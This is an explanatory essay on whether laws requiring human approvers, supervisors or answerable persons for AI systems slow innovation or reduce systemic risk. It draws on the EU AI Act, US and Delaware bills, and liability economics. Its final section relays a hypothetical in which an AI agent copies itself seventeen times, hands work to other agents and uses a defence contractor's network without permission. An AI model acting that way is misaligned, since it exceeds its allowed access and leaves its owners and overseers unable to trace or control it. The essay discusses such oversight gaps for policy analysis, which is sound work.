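# Do Mandatory Human Handlers Slow AI Innovation, or Reduce Systemic Risk and Support Adoption?

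## What a mandatory human handler is, and what each side claims

A mandatory human handler is a person whom the law requires to approve, supervise or answer for an artificial intelligence (AI) system. "Handler" is an informal word, and official documents use other terms. The European Union's AI Act provides for "human oversight" by "natural persons" (human beings, as distinct from companies, which the law also treats as persons). Australian government policy provides for "accountable officials", and a draft bill in the US state of Delaware for a "member representative". Many AI rules do not create a handler, because they make a company responsible without requiring any particular human to do anything.

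Interest in the idea has grown with AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a small shop in San Francisco where an agent called Luna decides on stock and prices and hires the staff. US law on who is responsible for an agent's mistakes is unsettled, though the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) expects courts and regulators to generally hold the people and companies behind it responsible. Some lawmakers want to go further and give a human a defined role. Supporters expect this to reduce accidents and make people more willing to use AI, while critics expect it to add delay and expense with little gain in safety.

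### Approvers, supervisors and answerable persons

An approver must authorise a system's individual decisions before they take effect, like a pharmacist who checks each prescription before handing it over. A supervisor watches a running system and can step in or stop it, but doesn't approve each action, like a ski lift attendant with a stop button within reach. An answerable person has to account for a system, and may face sanctions, without watching it operate. The holder of a bar's liquor licence is in roughly this position, since they can lose the licence if a bartender serves a fifteen-year-old, even if they were asleep at home at the time.

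These jobs cost very different amounts. Suppose a lender's system makes 10,000 decisions a day and an approver needs two minutes to check each one properly. That takes about 333 hours a day, or 42 people on eight-hour shifts, and payroll doubles if the volume does. A supervisor's cost depends mainly on hours of operation. Staffing one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four full-time workers, however many decisions the system makes. One person may not be able to follow ten million in a week, though. An answerable person works few hours on the system, but the employer must pay them extra for carrying the risk and fund any testing, insurance and paperwork they require before accepting responsibility. An approver also adds waiting time to every decision, while an answerable person is more likely to delay the launch.

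They also affect safety in different ways. An approver can stop a bad decision before it does harm, if they notice it. A supervisor usually sees trouble only after it has begun, and limits how far it goes. An answerable person may never look at a decision, and affects safety only if the prospect of sanctions leads them to take precautions beforehand, such as ordering more tests, narrowing the system's powers or refusing to launch.

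So evidence about one role does not settle the case for another. If experiments show that approvers accept a machine's errors, that counts against requiring approvers, but it doesn't show whether a director who stood to lose their job would have bought a better machine. The *Solicitors Journal* article *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* makes a similar distinction. It argues that the law should focus less on whether a human is nominally in the loop and more on who delegated authority to the system. Someone who accepts that argument could reject mandatory approvers and still want an answerable person.

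### What lawmakers require or propose

The AI Act contains the most detailed handler rules, but they cover only "high-risk" systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) divides these into two groups: products and safety components already covered by certain EU product laws, and systems for use in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

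The Act splits oversight duties between the provider, the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or similar control. The provider must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

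This is mostly a supervisor's job. Article 14 contains one true approver rule, for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer of such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in some police, border and asylum work. The Act does not make the overseer an answerable person, since fines for breaking these articles fall on the provider or the deployer. Laux and Ruschemeier also see a mismatch in the Act, which gives the provider the duty concerning automation bias even though the deployer chooses the overseers and shapes their working conditions.

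Nobody has yet had to comply with Article 14, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so no before-and-after study of the article can exist yet. The article may not apply to many agents at all, because, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, an agent can be an AI system under the Act without being high-risk.

Australia's federal government instead makes a person answerable. Its Policy for the responsible use of AI in government, in force since September 2024, requires each agency it covers to designate an accountable official, who is responsible for carrying out the policy there. A December 2025 revision adds accountable owners for particular uses of AI. An agency may give the official's job to one individual or the chair of a committee, or split it among several people, so responsibility may not rest with one person.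 The policy is administrative, not a statute. It binds government bodies but not private firms, and carries no fines of its own.

In the United States, two bills in Congress would put responsibility on companies more than on designated humans. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported it pending before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill covers agents that consumers authorise to shop, post or manage accounts for them on large online platforms. The June discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* requires the agent's provider to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator. The provider must also take reasonable measures to ensure that its agents act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep real-time records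 and do nothing to benefit themselves at the user's expense. The FTC can strike a provider off the register for a pattern of violations.

None of those duties requires an employee of the provider to approve or watch anything. The human in the scheme is the user, who grants the agent its authority and can revoke it. The news site CyberScoop reported that providers would also have to link each agent to its human operator's identity, which would help trace the agent but would not require anyone to supervise it. In one odd exception, the draft counts a person who runs an agent purely for themselves as a provider, so a hobbyist with a home-made shopping agent would have to register and answer for it.

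A harsher bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.

Delaware is considering a move in the other direction. In 2025 its AI Commission began work on a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial with some rules suspended, for "agentic" AI in corporate governance (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025). The resulting draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a new kind of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company, whose manager is an AI agent. The company has a single "member", comparable to a sole shareholder, which during the trial must be a legal entity and not an individual. The phrase "only a single human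 needed" in the headline of Cawley (2026) is therefore inexact. The draft gives humans two roles. An applicant must name a contact person, and an individual called the "member representative" acts for the member. Neither has to watch the agent, which the draft defines as software that acts "without routine human supervision or intervention".

The member must keep the company adequately capitalised. A member that does so is largely shielded from the company's debts, unless it uses the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or lets it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. The draft therefore relaxes human responsibility, whereas a handler law would add to it. Because of the exceptions, a French news site overstated the change when it wrote, under the headline *« Aucun humain aux commandes »* ("No human at the controls"), that owners would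 escape all responsibility. Quinn reported on 19 November 2026 that nobody had yet introduced the draft in the state's General Assembly. It has also drawn attention in Washington, where James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to request documents, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

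### The claims for and against

Supporters' first argument is about liability. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a "legal attribution gap": technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had permission to use a resource, but not who is legally responsible for what it did. The paper proposes registering every AI system to one or more identified legal persons, which can include companies. A handler law would go further by requiring a human. If supporters are right, injured people should find a defendant sooner and recover compensation more often where a handler exists. The claim fails if the named person had no real control or no money, even if that person is clearly identified.

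Naming a responsible party can also leave open who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a good hotel in New York and gets a far more expensive room than expected. Senator Warner's bill does not settle this question. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) from his office leaves proposals on harm from fraud, misuse and "genuine mistake" to the FTC and a working group of other agencies.

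Supporters also claim that handlers make failures rarer and smaller. To test this, researchers would compare similar systems with and without a handler, measuring serious errors per thousand decisions or per hour of operation, and the size of the losses. Raw totals would be misleading, because a rule that halved the use of AI would roughly halve the number of AI accidents without making any system safer.

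They also claim that people and firms will use AI more readily when they know that a human answers for it. Senator Warner linked accountability to growth in a June statement from his office (2026), promising a framework that "promotes innovation" and insisting that agents "must be accountable to the people they serve". If the claim is right, customers offered the same service at the same price should choose it more often when it comes with a handler. Polls showing that customers like the idea are not enough to support the claim.

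The critics' claim about cost is the easiest to check, because companies keep records of wages, training and insurance. On delay, they expect companies to take longer to put a finished system on sale, or to launch it first in another country. They also expect fewer new firms to enter the lines of business that a handler law covers, and established firms to gain market share, because a bank with 50,000 employees can spread the cost of a compliance officer over far more transactions than a start-up with five people can.

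Critics also claim that mandatory handlers add little safety, because a handler who approves nearly everything will approve most errors too. Gardhouse and colleagues make a similar point about agents, judging the AI Act's oversight rules ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. If critics are right, error rates should hardly change when a firm adds or removes a handler.

The two sides directly contradict each other only on safety. Handlers could both raise costs, as critics say, and prevent accidents, as supporters say, in which case the dispute would be over whether the benefit justified the cost. Firms would not necessarily welcome clear liability. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability (liability without proof of fault) would discourage the use of agents if firms had no practical way to manage the risk or insure against it.

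### Innovation, adoption and systemic risk

"Slowing AI" can mean slowing innovation or slowing adoption, though much of the public argument treats them as one thing. Innovation is the creation of new systems and new uses for them, and researchers measure it by products launched, firms founded or patents filed. Adoption is the spread of existing systems, measured by how many people or organisations use them and for how much of their work. A handler law could reduce innovation in medical AI by driving out small developers, yet increase adoption by reassuring hospitals about the products that remain. Repealing the law might bring many new products that hospitals declined to buy.

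In this dispute, systemic risk is the risk that failures spread between organisations or strike many at once. (The AI Act uses the term more narrowly, for risks tied to the most capable general-purpose models.) It can rise even as the average system gets safer. For example, if a hundred firms each have their own AI system, and each system fails independently in 2% of years, an average of two firms suffer a failure each year, and ten or more would do so in the same year less than once in ten thousand years. Suppose a handler law halves the failure rate to 1%, but makes compliance so expensive that all hundred firms end up buying from the one supplier able to afford it. An average of only one firm a year now suffers a failure, and a regulator who looked only at that average would call the law a success. But about once a century, all hundred firms would suffer a failure in the same year.

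The numbers are invented, and a handler law would not necessarily concentrate a market like this. A supervisor with a working stop button could just as well keep one firm's failure from spreading to the next. But we can't infer lower systemic risk from fewer errors per decision, or lower adoption from fewer start-ups.

### Why handler duties are hard to study

Rules that require a human handler almost always impose other duties too. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs human oversight, but also risk management, data controls, technical documentation, automatic logs, and tests of accuracy and cybersecurity. The Delaware draft requires a member representative along with minimum capital, disclosures to trading partners, signed records of everything the agent does, and a proven ability to shut the agent down. A state committee would choose the applicants and could exempt them from other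 laws. If the trial companies did well, the reason might be the capital or the screening rather than the representative. The trial would also provide little evidence about public trust, because the draft's definitions let the companies test their services only on other organisations, not on individual consumers.

The problem is easy to write down. Let ΔY be the change in some outcome, such as accidents per thousand decisions, after a new law takes effect. Then

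ΔY = H + R + I + T

where H is the effect of the handler duty, R the effect of the other rules in the package, I the effect of their working together (a stop button is worth more with someone trained to press it), and T whatever would have changed anyway as the technology improved. A plain before-and-after comparison yields only the sum. A natural experiment, in which a law affects some firms and not others, can remove T, because the unaffected firms experienced the same technical progress. It cannot separate H from R and I. For that, researchers would need two groups of firms under identical rules except for the handler, and legislators rarely draft laws that way.

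Even a small private trial can run into this problem. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, which lost money. A later attempt at the company's offices went much better, but by then Anthropic had improved the models and added better oversight tools, including a second AI agent as "chief executive", so the two results don't show how much the oversight contributed.

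Almost no study isolates the effect of a handler duty from the effects of the rules around it. Laboratory researchers come closest because they can change the human's role and hold everything else fixed, but they observe a few hours of behaviour, not a firm's decision whether to enter a market. To study effects over years, researchers have had to turn to older regulated fields, including medical implants, company accounts, banking and road vehicles. Those fields also combine several rules, and the people who gave approval or were answerable mostly dealt with machines and ledgers far slower than an AI agent.

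## What economic theory predicts about care, innovation and shared failures

Economists can use a model to isolate the effect of a single rule, but the results depend heavily on the assumptions. Most of the models below don't include a human handler. They describe firms that decide how careful to be and whether to launch a product. A handler would be one precaution such a firm could buy.

### Why liability makes firms careful, and when it fails

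Suppose a firm spends x on care, and the yearly chance of an accident, p(x), falls as it spends more. An accident does harm h to other people. Society does best when the firm picks the x that makes

x + p(x)h

as small as possible. At that point the last euro of care prevents one euro of expected harm. A firm that never pays for accidents has no financial reason to spend anything. If it must pay its victims in full, its own costs become x + p(x)h, the same sum, so a firm that only wants to save money chooses the level of care that suits everyone. On this reasoning a handler law is unnecessary, because a firm would hire a supervisor whenever the supervisor was worth the wages.

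Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows how two ordinary facts spoil this result. A firm with assets y can't pay more than y. And some victims never sue, perhaps because they can't trace the harm to its source, so the firm pays only with some probability q. It therefore minimises

x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}

where min{h, y} is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. If q is below 1, or the assets are smaller than the harm, the firm takes too little care.

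Economists call a firm "judgment-proof" if it can't pay in full for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability. Judgment-proof people and firms also take on too many risky activities. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars in damage, because the utility can lose only the $100 million.

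A safety rule avoids this weakness because poor and rich firms alike must comply before they may operate. But regulators rarely know how dangerous each firm is, so they set one standard for all, which is too strict for some firms and too lax for others. In a numerical example from Shavell's 1983 model, an accident does between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm. The best uniform rule makes every firm spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than that rule when firms have $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, and also when firms have $70,000 and victims sue 65% of the time. The rule does better when those figures fall to $60,000 and 50%. In the cases where liability does better, combining it with a rule works better still. The required spending is then lowered to $70 or $76, because the more dangerous firms do more than the rule requires for fear of being sued.

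*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists administrative cost as a fourth factor, beside knowledge of the risk, ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit. Regulators have to check compliance all the time, while courts need to act only after someone comes to harm.

A handler mandate is an unusual safety rule because it requires a person and leaves most of the precautions to that person. This partly makes up for what the regulator doesn't know, since someone inside the firm may know which outputs look wrong. But the handler works for the firm, and a firm that would lose little from an accident has little reason to give the handler time, information or permission to stop anything.

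### A handler mandate and two products

Take a firm whose AI system does 10 million euros of harm to outsiders if it fails, which has a 2% chance of happening in any year. A supervisor costs 60,000 euros a year and cuts that chance to 1%. The firm can pay at most 1 million euros in damages. Users gain 200,000 euros a year from the product, over and above what they pay for it. (All these figures are invented.)

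For society, the supervisor is worth hiring, because a salary of 60,000 euros prevents 100,000 euros of expected harm (1% of 10 million). The firm won't hire one, because it would save only 10,000 euros (1% of its 1 million in assets). Under strict liability, it would need assets of 6 million for the saving to cover the salary. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care. Assets of 3 million would then be enough if courts counted the supervisor as sufficient care, because hiring one would remove the firm's whole expected bill instead of half. Shavell's 1986 paper proves the general result that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence.

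If the law requires the supervisor, the firm's yearly costs rise from 20,000 euros in expected damages to 70,000, made up of the 60,000 salary and 10,000 in expected damages. A product that earns 90,000 a year before these costs still launches, and society gains 40,000 a year from the mandate. A weaker product that earns 50,000 would now lose 20,000 a year, so the firm drops it. Society then loses the 50,000 a year that this product would have been worth without the mandate (50,000 in earnings plus 200,000 in gains to users, less 200,000 in expected harm).

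If s is the share of products that are of the weaker kind, the mandate pays when

(1 − s) × 40,000 > s × 50,000

which means when s is below 4/9, or about 44%. This limit moves quickly with the handler's effectiveness:

| Yearly chance of failure with a handler | Society's gain per product still launched (euros) | Mandate pays if weaker products make up less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90,000 | 64% |
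| 1.0% | 40,000 | 44% |
| 1.2% | 20,000 | 29% |
| 1.4% | 0 | never pays |
| 1.5% | −10,000 | never pays |

If a handler cuts the risk only to 1.4%, the harm prevented is just enough to cover the handler's salary, so the mandate has no net benefit to offset the lost products. Cutting the risk to 1.2% instead of 1% lowers the limit from 44% to 29%, but detecting that difference would take many years of accident records.

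The result also depends on the users' gain of 200,000 euros. If they gained less than 150,000, the weaker product would do more harm than good, and the mandate would help by driving it off the market. But requiring a handler is a poor way to remove harmful products, because the salary drives out the least profitable products rather than the most harmful ones.

Making the firm pay the full 10 million would do worse here than the mandate. The firm would hire the supervisor willingly, but its costs would reach 160,000 a year and it would drop both products, even though with a supervisor they would be worth 130,000 and 90,000 a year to society. It would drop them because it would bear all of the harm but collect only part of the benefit. If it could charge users about 20,000 more in total, or get a subsidy of that size, it would keep even the weaker product under the mandate.

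### Reaching firms that can't pay

Lawmakers can also require judgment-proof firms to carry liability insurance, so that they pay for the risk through their premiums. Shavell's 1986 analysis shows that this leads to proper care only if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is and price the policy accordingly. Otherwise, an insured firm may take less care than an uninsured one, because the uninsured firm risks its own assets. Shavell gives the training of a nuclear plant's operators as an example of something insurers may find hard to judge. An insurer could easily check that an AI firm employs a supervisor, but would find it much harder to tell whether the supervisor pays attention. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work? (2025)* adds that insurers can influence only harms for which firms are liable.

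A minimum-asset rule, like the capital requirement in the Delaware draft, addresses the problem directly. But Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that it can shut out firms that ought to operate. In his earlier example, a chemical plant could do several million dollars of damage but has expected losses of only $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who could afford the $100,000. It would exclude many AI start-ups in the same way.

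Lawmakers can also threaten an individual with penalties. An employee usually has less money than their employer, so making the answerable employee pay damages adds little deterrence. The threat of losing a job, a licence or their liberty works even on people who have no money. Shavell makes this argument for criminal penalties, while noting that they are expensive for society to impose. He also argues that extending liability to someone other than the injurer reduces risk only to the extent that the other party has something to lose and can control what the injurer does. A handler with no power to delay a launch does not have that control.

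Blaming the handler can even make designers less careful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* applies the standard economic principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost. It argues that the human who approves an agent's last step is currently exposed to liability, while the designer of the memory or retrieval component that caused the error is not. If a handler law shifted more of the blame onto that human, designers would have even less reason to fix the component. A law that made the handler responsible without reducing anyone else's responsibility would not have this effect.

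### Whether a clear duty speeds up investment

Supporters of handler laws sometimes argue that firms would rather have a known duty than an unknown liability. The theory behind this is about investments a firm can't undo. Bernanke shows in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that a firm should make such an investment only when the cost of waiting exceeds the value of what it would learn. Uncertainty makes waiting more valuable, so firms invest less today.

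Suppose a product costs 1 million euros to develop. In a year, courts will settle who pays for its errors, and the product will be worth either 1.5 million or 0.7 million, with equal probability. Investing today yields an average profit of 100,000. If the firm waits, it can invest only if the product is worth 1.5 million, for an average profit of 250,000, or about 227,000 in today's money at a 10% discount rate, so it waits. Now suppose a clear handler duty fixes the product's value at 1.15 million. The firm would learn nothing by waiting, so it invests today for a profit of 150,000.

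Under the clear duty, the firm is certain to invest, and it does so sooner. It is also worse off, because waiting was worth 227,000. A firm could therefore sensibly lobby against a rule that would speed up its investment. If the duty had fixed the value at 0.9 million, the firm would have cancelled the product at once.

In *Wait-and-See*, Stokey (2013) studies a firm that expects a tax change but doesn't know the new rate. The firm saves up cash and projects until it learns the rate, then invests in a burst, which is smaller if the rate is high. By analogy, a long debate over a handler law could itself slow investment, and passing the law would end that delay even if the law were no improvement. But Stokey's firm can wait only because nobody else is likely to take its projects. Companies racing to build the same kind of agent can't safely pause for a year, so uncertainty should delay them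 much less.

Courts also make mistakes, which can deter firms that have done nothing wrong. *Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) models a market in which some firms are safe and need no extra precautions, but a court may wrongly decide after an accident that they did. Some safe firms stay out of the market because of this risk. A regulator can bring them back by ruling in advance on whether a firm needs the precautions and protecting those that don't from later damages. The paper finds that complete protection is best when the activity benefits society even if an unsafe firm skips its precautions. When it doesn't, the regulator should only reduce the damages. The model assumes that firms capture less than the full social benefit of their activity and that the government can't subsidise them. Without the gap between private and social benefit, ordinary negligence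 law would work just as well.

A handler law would provide this kind of reassurance only if employing a suitable handler protected the firm in court. If the law created the duty but left liability as unclear as before, the firm would have to pay for a handler and would still be unsure when it could be held liable. It might also worry about whether a judge would find its handler competent enough. The before-and-after studies cover the measured effects of liability on innovation.

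### Formal models of AI regulation

The examples so far assume that everyone knows the odds of failure. With AI nobody does, and several recent models start from that uncertainty.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If disaster strikes, some sectors can't switch back. A planner who cares about everyone should adopt the new technology in a sector when

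αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × L

The left side is the extra output today, where Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies and α is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is how fast it would arrive if it is coming, η is the chance that the sector gets stuck, and L is the long-run loss if it does.

Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the estimated probability that the technology is capable of causing one, so the technology becomes worth adopting in more sectors. Suppose people start with an estimate of 20%, and disasters would occur at a rate of 10% a year if the technology is dangerous. Ten years without a disaster would lower the estimate to about 8%. Adoption should therefore be gradual, usually slow at first and faster later. Firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for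 each sector can correct this. Where such taxes are impractical, a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors still helps.

More surprisingly, Acemoglu and Lensman find that, after an initial period, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption. They assume that the damage grows in step with the technology's power, and that people learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology. If people learned mainly by using it, slower adoption would delay that learning, a drawback the model leaves out. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) reports that Gans (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion on those grounds, finding that learning by doing may justify faster adoption as long as people can reverse it.

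Neither model includes handlers, but a handler could matter by making adoption easier to reverse. A supervisor who can shut a system down, and staff who still know how to work without it, lower η. Halving η halves the right side of the inequality, so more sectors should adopt sooner. This is perhaps the best theoretical support for the claim that handlers could speed up adoption. It would not apply to a handler who only approved individual decisions while the firm gradually lost the ability to work without the system.

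Guerreiro and colleagues model a developer that is more optimistic than the public about the harm its system could do to others. Making the developer pay for any harm that occurs works well if both sides hold the same beliefs, but fails if they don't, because the developer expects to pay little and releases the system anyway. This can happen even if the developer can pay in full. If the firm in the worked example could pay the full 10 million euros, but believed its risk was 0.2% and that a supervisor would halve it, it would expect a supervisor to save it 10,000 euros a year and wouldn't hire one.

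A tax based on expected harm could correct this only if the regulator knew what the developer really believed, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a regulator can instead reach the best outcome by requiring a limited trial and then approving or withdrawing the system. They assume that the public's beliefs are the right standard, that everyone sees the trial results, and that withdrawal removes all later harm. Their result favours having an outside regulator approve the system, rather than a handler employed by the developer, who may well share the developer's optimism.

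The law's effect also depends on which company it burdens. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it, each adding some safety. They find that a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe.

A simple example based on their equations shows why. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the two companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no regulation, each adds 1 unit, for a total of 2, and earns a profit of 3. If a regulator requires the specialist to ensure a total of at least 1.8, the developer can add nothing, knowing that the specialist has to make up the difference. The specialist then spends 3.24 and its profit falls to 0.36, while the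 developer's profit rises to 3.6 and total safety falls to 1.8. Laufer and colleagues find that well-chosen standards for both companies can avoid this and may leave both better off.

Handler laws might lead a developer to leave errors for its customers' handlers to catch. But the result depends on the specialist having to reach a fixed level of safety whatever the developer does. If the law required only a handler, better work by the developer would still make the final product safer, so the developer would keep some reason to do it.

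In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the cost of having AI do a task and the cost of having a human verify the result. The cost of automation keeps falling as computing improves, but human time and experience limit how far the cost of verification can fall. As the gap widens, more work becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and firms profit from using AI unchecked while others bear much of the risk. The supply of good checkers may also shrink, because AI takes over the junior work that used to train them. If this is right, legally required approvers would become more expensive relative to the work every year, while firms became less willing to hire them voluntarily. The size of this effect depends heavily on how fast better tools can improve human checking, and the paper urges heavy investment in it.

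### Failures that strike many firms at once

A handler who is worth the cost to one firm may still do little to reduce systemic risk. In the earlier example, a hundred firms all buy from one supplier, and each year there is a 1% chance that a hidden fault in its model makes them all fail. If each firm instead had an independent 1% chance of failing each year, ten or more would fail in the same year only about once in 13 million years.

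Suppose each firm now hires a supervisor who is good at catching the firm's own mistakes, such as bad data or a wrong setting. This reduces the independent failures but does nothing about the hidden fault, because every firm has set the system up correctly and every supervisor sees normal output until the fault appears.

The outcome then depends on how fast the harm builds up. If it takes a day, and each supervisor separately has a 90% chance of stopping the system in time, about ten firms fail instead of 100. If it takes seconds, all 100 fail as before. Supervisors who had the same training and watch the same dashboard may also succeed or fail together, in which case their 90% success rate means a 10% chance that they all miss the problem.

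Shared warnings help when a fault spreads gradually. Suppose a fault hits one more of 100 firms every hour, and does its damage before that firm's supervisor understands what is wrong. If the first firm's supervisor takes three hours to identify the fault and two more to alert the other firms, which switch off at once, about five firms are harmed and 95 are not. Without the warning, all 100 could fail in turn. But a firm that sends a warning admits to a failure, perhaps to people who will sue it, while most of the benefit goes to its competitors. Firms will therefore share too little unless the law requires them to share warnings or protects them when they do. Even when a warning works, customers of 95 firms lose the service at the same time.

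One supervisor at the model's supplier, with the power to withdraw the model everywhere, might achieve more than 100 supervisors could at the firms that use it. A mandate that applies only to deployers therefore puts handlers in the wrong place to deal with shared failures.

Supervisors who can't keep up may also turn to AI for help. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because both can have the same blind spots. A firm might meet its legal duty with a human who relies on a checking tool built on the same model it is meant to check. That human would then tend to miss the same errors that other firms were missing.

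Shared failures also undermine insurance. If each failure costs 10 million euros and failures are independent, an insurer that covers all 100 firms with 50 million in reserves will be unable to pay every claim in only about one year in 1,900. If the failures all come from one faulty model, claims reach 1 billion in a single year about once a century, and the insurer is itself judgment-proof.

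## Legal analysis of whether naming a person makes liability clearer

In Shavell's model, firms take too little care when their victims often fail to make them pay. Supporters of handler laws expect that naming a person will make such failures rarer. Whether it does depends on why victims fail. To recover anything, victims have to find out who is behind the AI system, show that this person or company is legally liable, and prove whatever degree of fault the law requires.

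Naming a handler is like having the number plate of a van that hit a parked car and drove off. The car's owner can use the plate to find out who owns the van, but it doesn't settle whether the van's owner, the driver, the driver's employer or a careless garage should pay, or whether anyone has to prove carelessness.

Suppose victims of AI systems can identify who is behind the system in 50% of cases. In 60% of those cases the law makes that party liable, and in half of what remains the victim can prove fault. Then

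0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15%

of victims win. A law that made every system traceable would double this to 30%. But if victims could already identify the party in 95% of cases, the same law would raise their success rate only from 28.5% to 30%. (The percentages are invented.) Naming someone therefore helps most where victims can't trace the system, and adds little when a company's name is at the top of the web page.

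### The view that existing law is enough

In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The airline's name was at the top of the web page. The chatbot incorrectly replied that passengers could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, and the airline refused a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

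Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It applied the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation, under which a company must take reasonable care to make its statements accurate. Air Canada had not done so, and it couldn't explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt did not have to identify an employee who was at fault, and a handler would not have strengthened the claim.

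Other courts need not follow the ruling, though. Hedley (2024), in a message to a mailing list of private-law scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially. Air Canada also defended itself badly, giving the tribunal neither information about how the chatbot worked nor the contract terms the airline relied on. The mistake was unusually easy to prove because the correct policy was on another page of the same site. A better-prepared company with a more complicated system could dispute for much longer whether it had been careless.

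Since 1 January 2026, California law has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

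The statute is narrow. It does not make anyone liable who wasn't liable before, and the victim must still prove the rest of the case. Companies that contributed to the same AI system can still blame one another, though not the system itself. Baker McKenzie expects older product-liability rules, such as those on defective components and failures to warn, to matter in these disputes.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission and Ofcom work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (30 October 2026), sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. According to JD Supra's *DRCF Paper On The Future Of Agentic AI*, the forum took the position in an earlier paper that an organisation's legal responsibility stays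 the same however autonomous its agents are. On 16 November, the regulators sent ministers a DRCF joint letter (2026) describing what they expect of firms selling such agents.

Firms can tell from this whom a regulator will pursue. But a regulator can fine a firm without any victim receiving money, so this only partly settles who pays for harm. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) summarises an April post in which the forum warned that autonomous systems were blurring liability, consent and user control. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, quotes an official at the data-protection regulator as saying that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The same announcement acknowledged that current ways of training large models make it technically difficult to comply with data-protection law, and the regulator is raising the limits of that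 law with the government.

### Where the existing rules run out

The airline case would have gone differently if nobody had known whose chatbot it was. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 whose AI agent offers to speed up the internet connection. Someone accepts, and the agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and passes some of the work to cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI calls because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. An agent that nobody admits to owning appears in the logs, and the open-source agents no longer exist.

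In one version of the story, the culprit is a stranger who used a network-improvement service to lay a trap. A register of handlers might then make things worse by leading investigators to the householder, who is easy to find but did almost nothing, because the stranger is unlikely to have registered. Arbel and colleagues add that even honest users have reason to prefer untraceable agents, because anyone who runs an agent risks liability for it.

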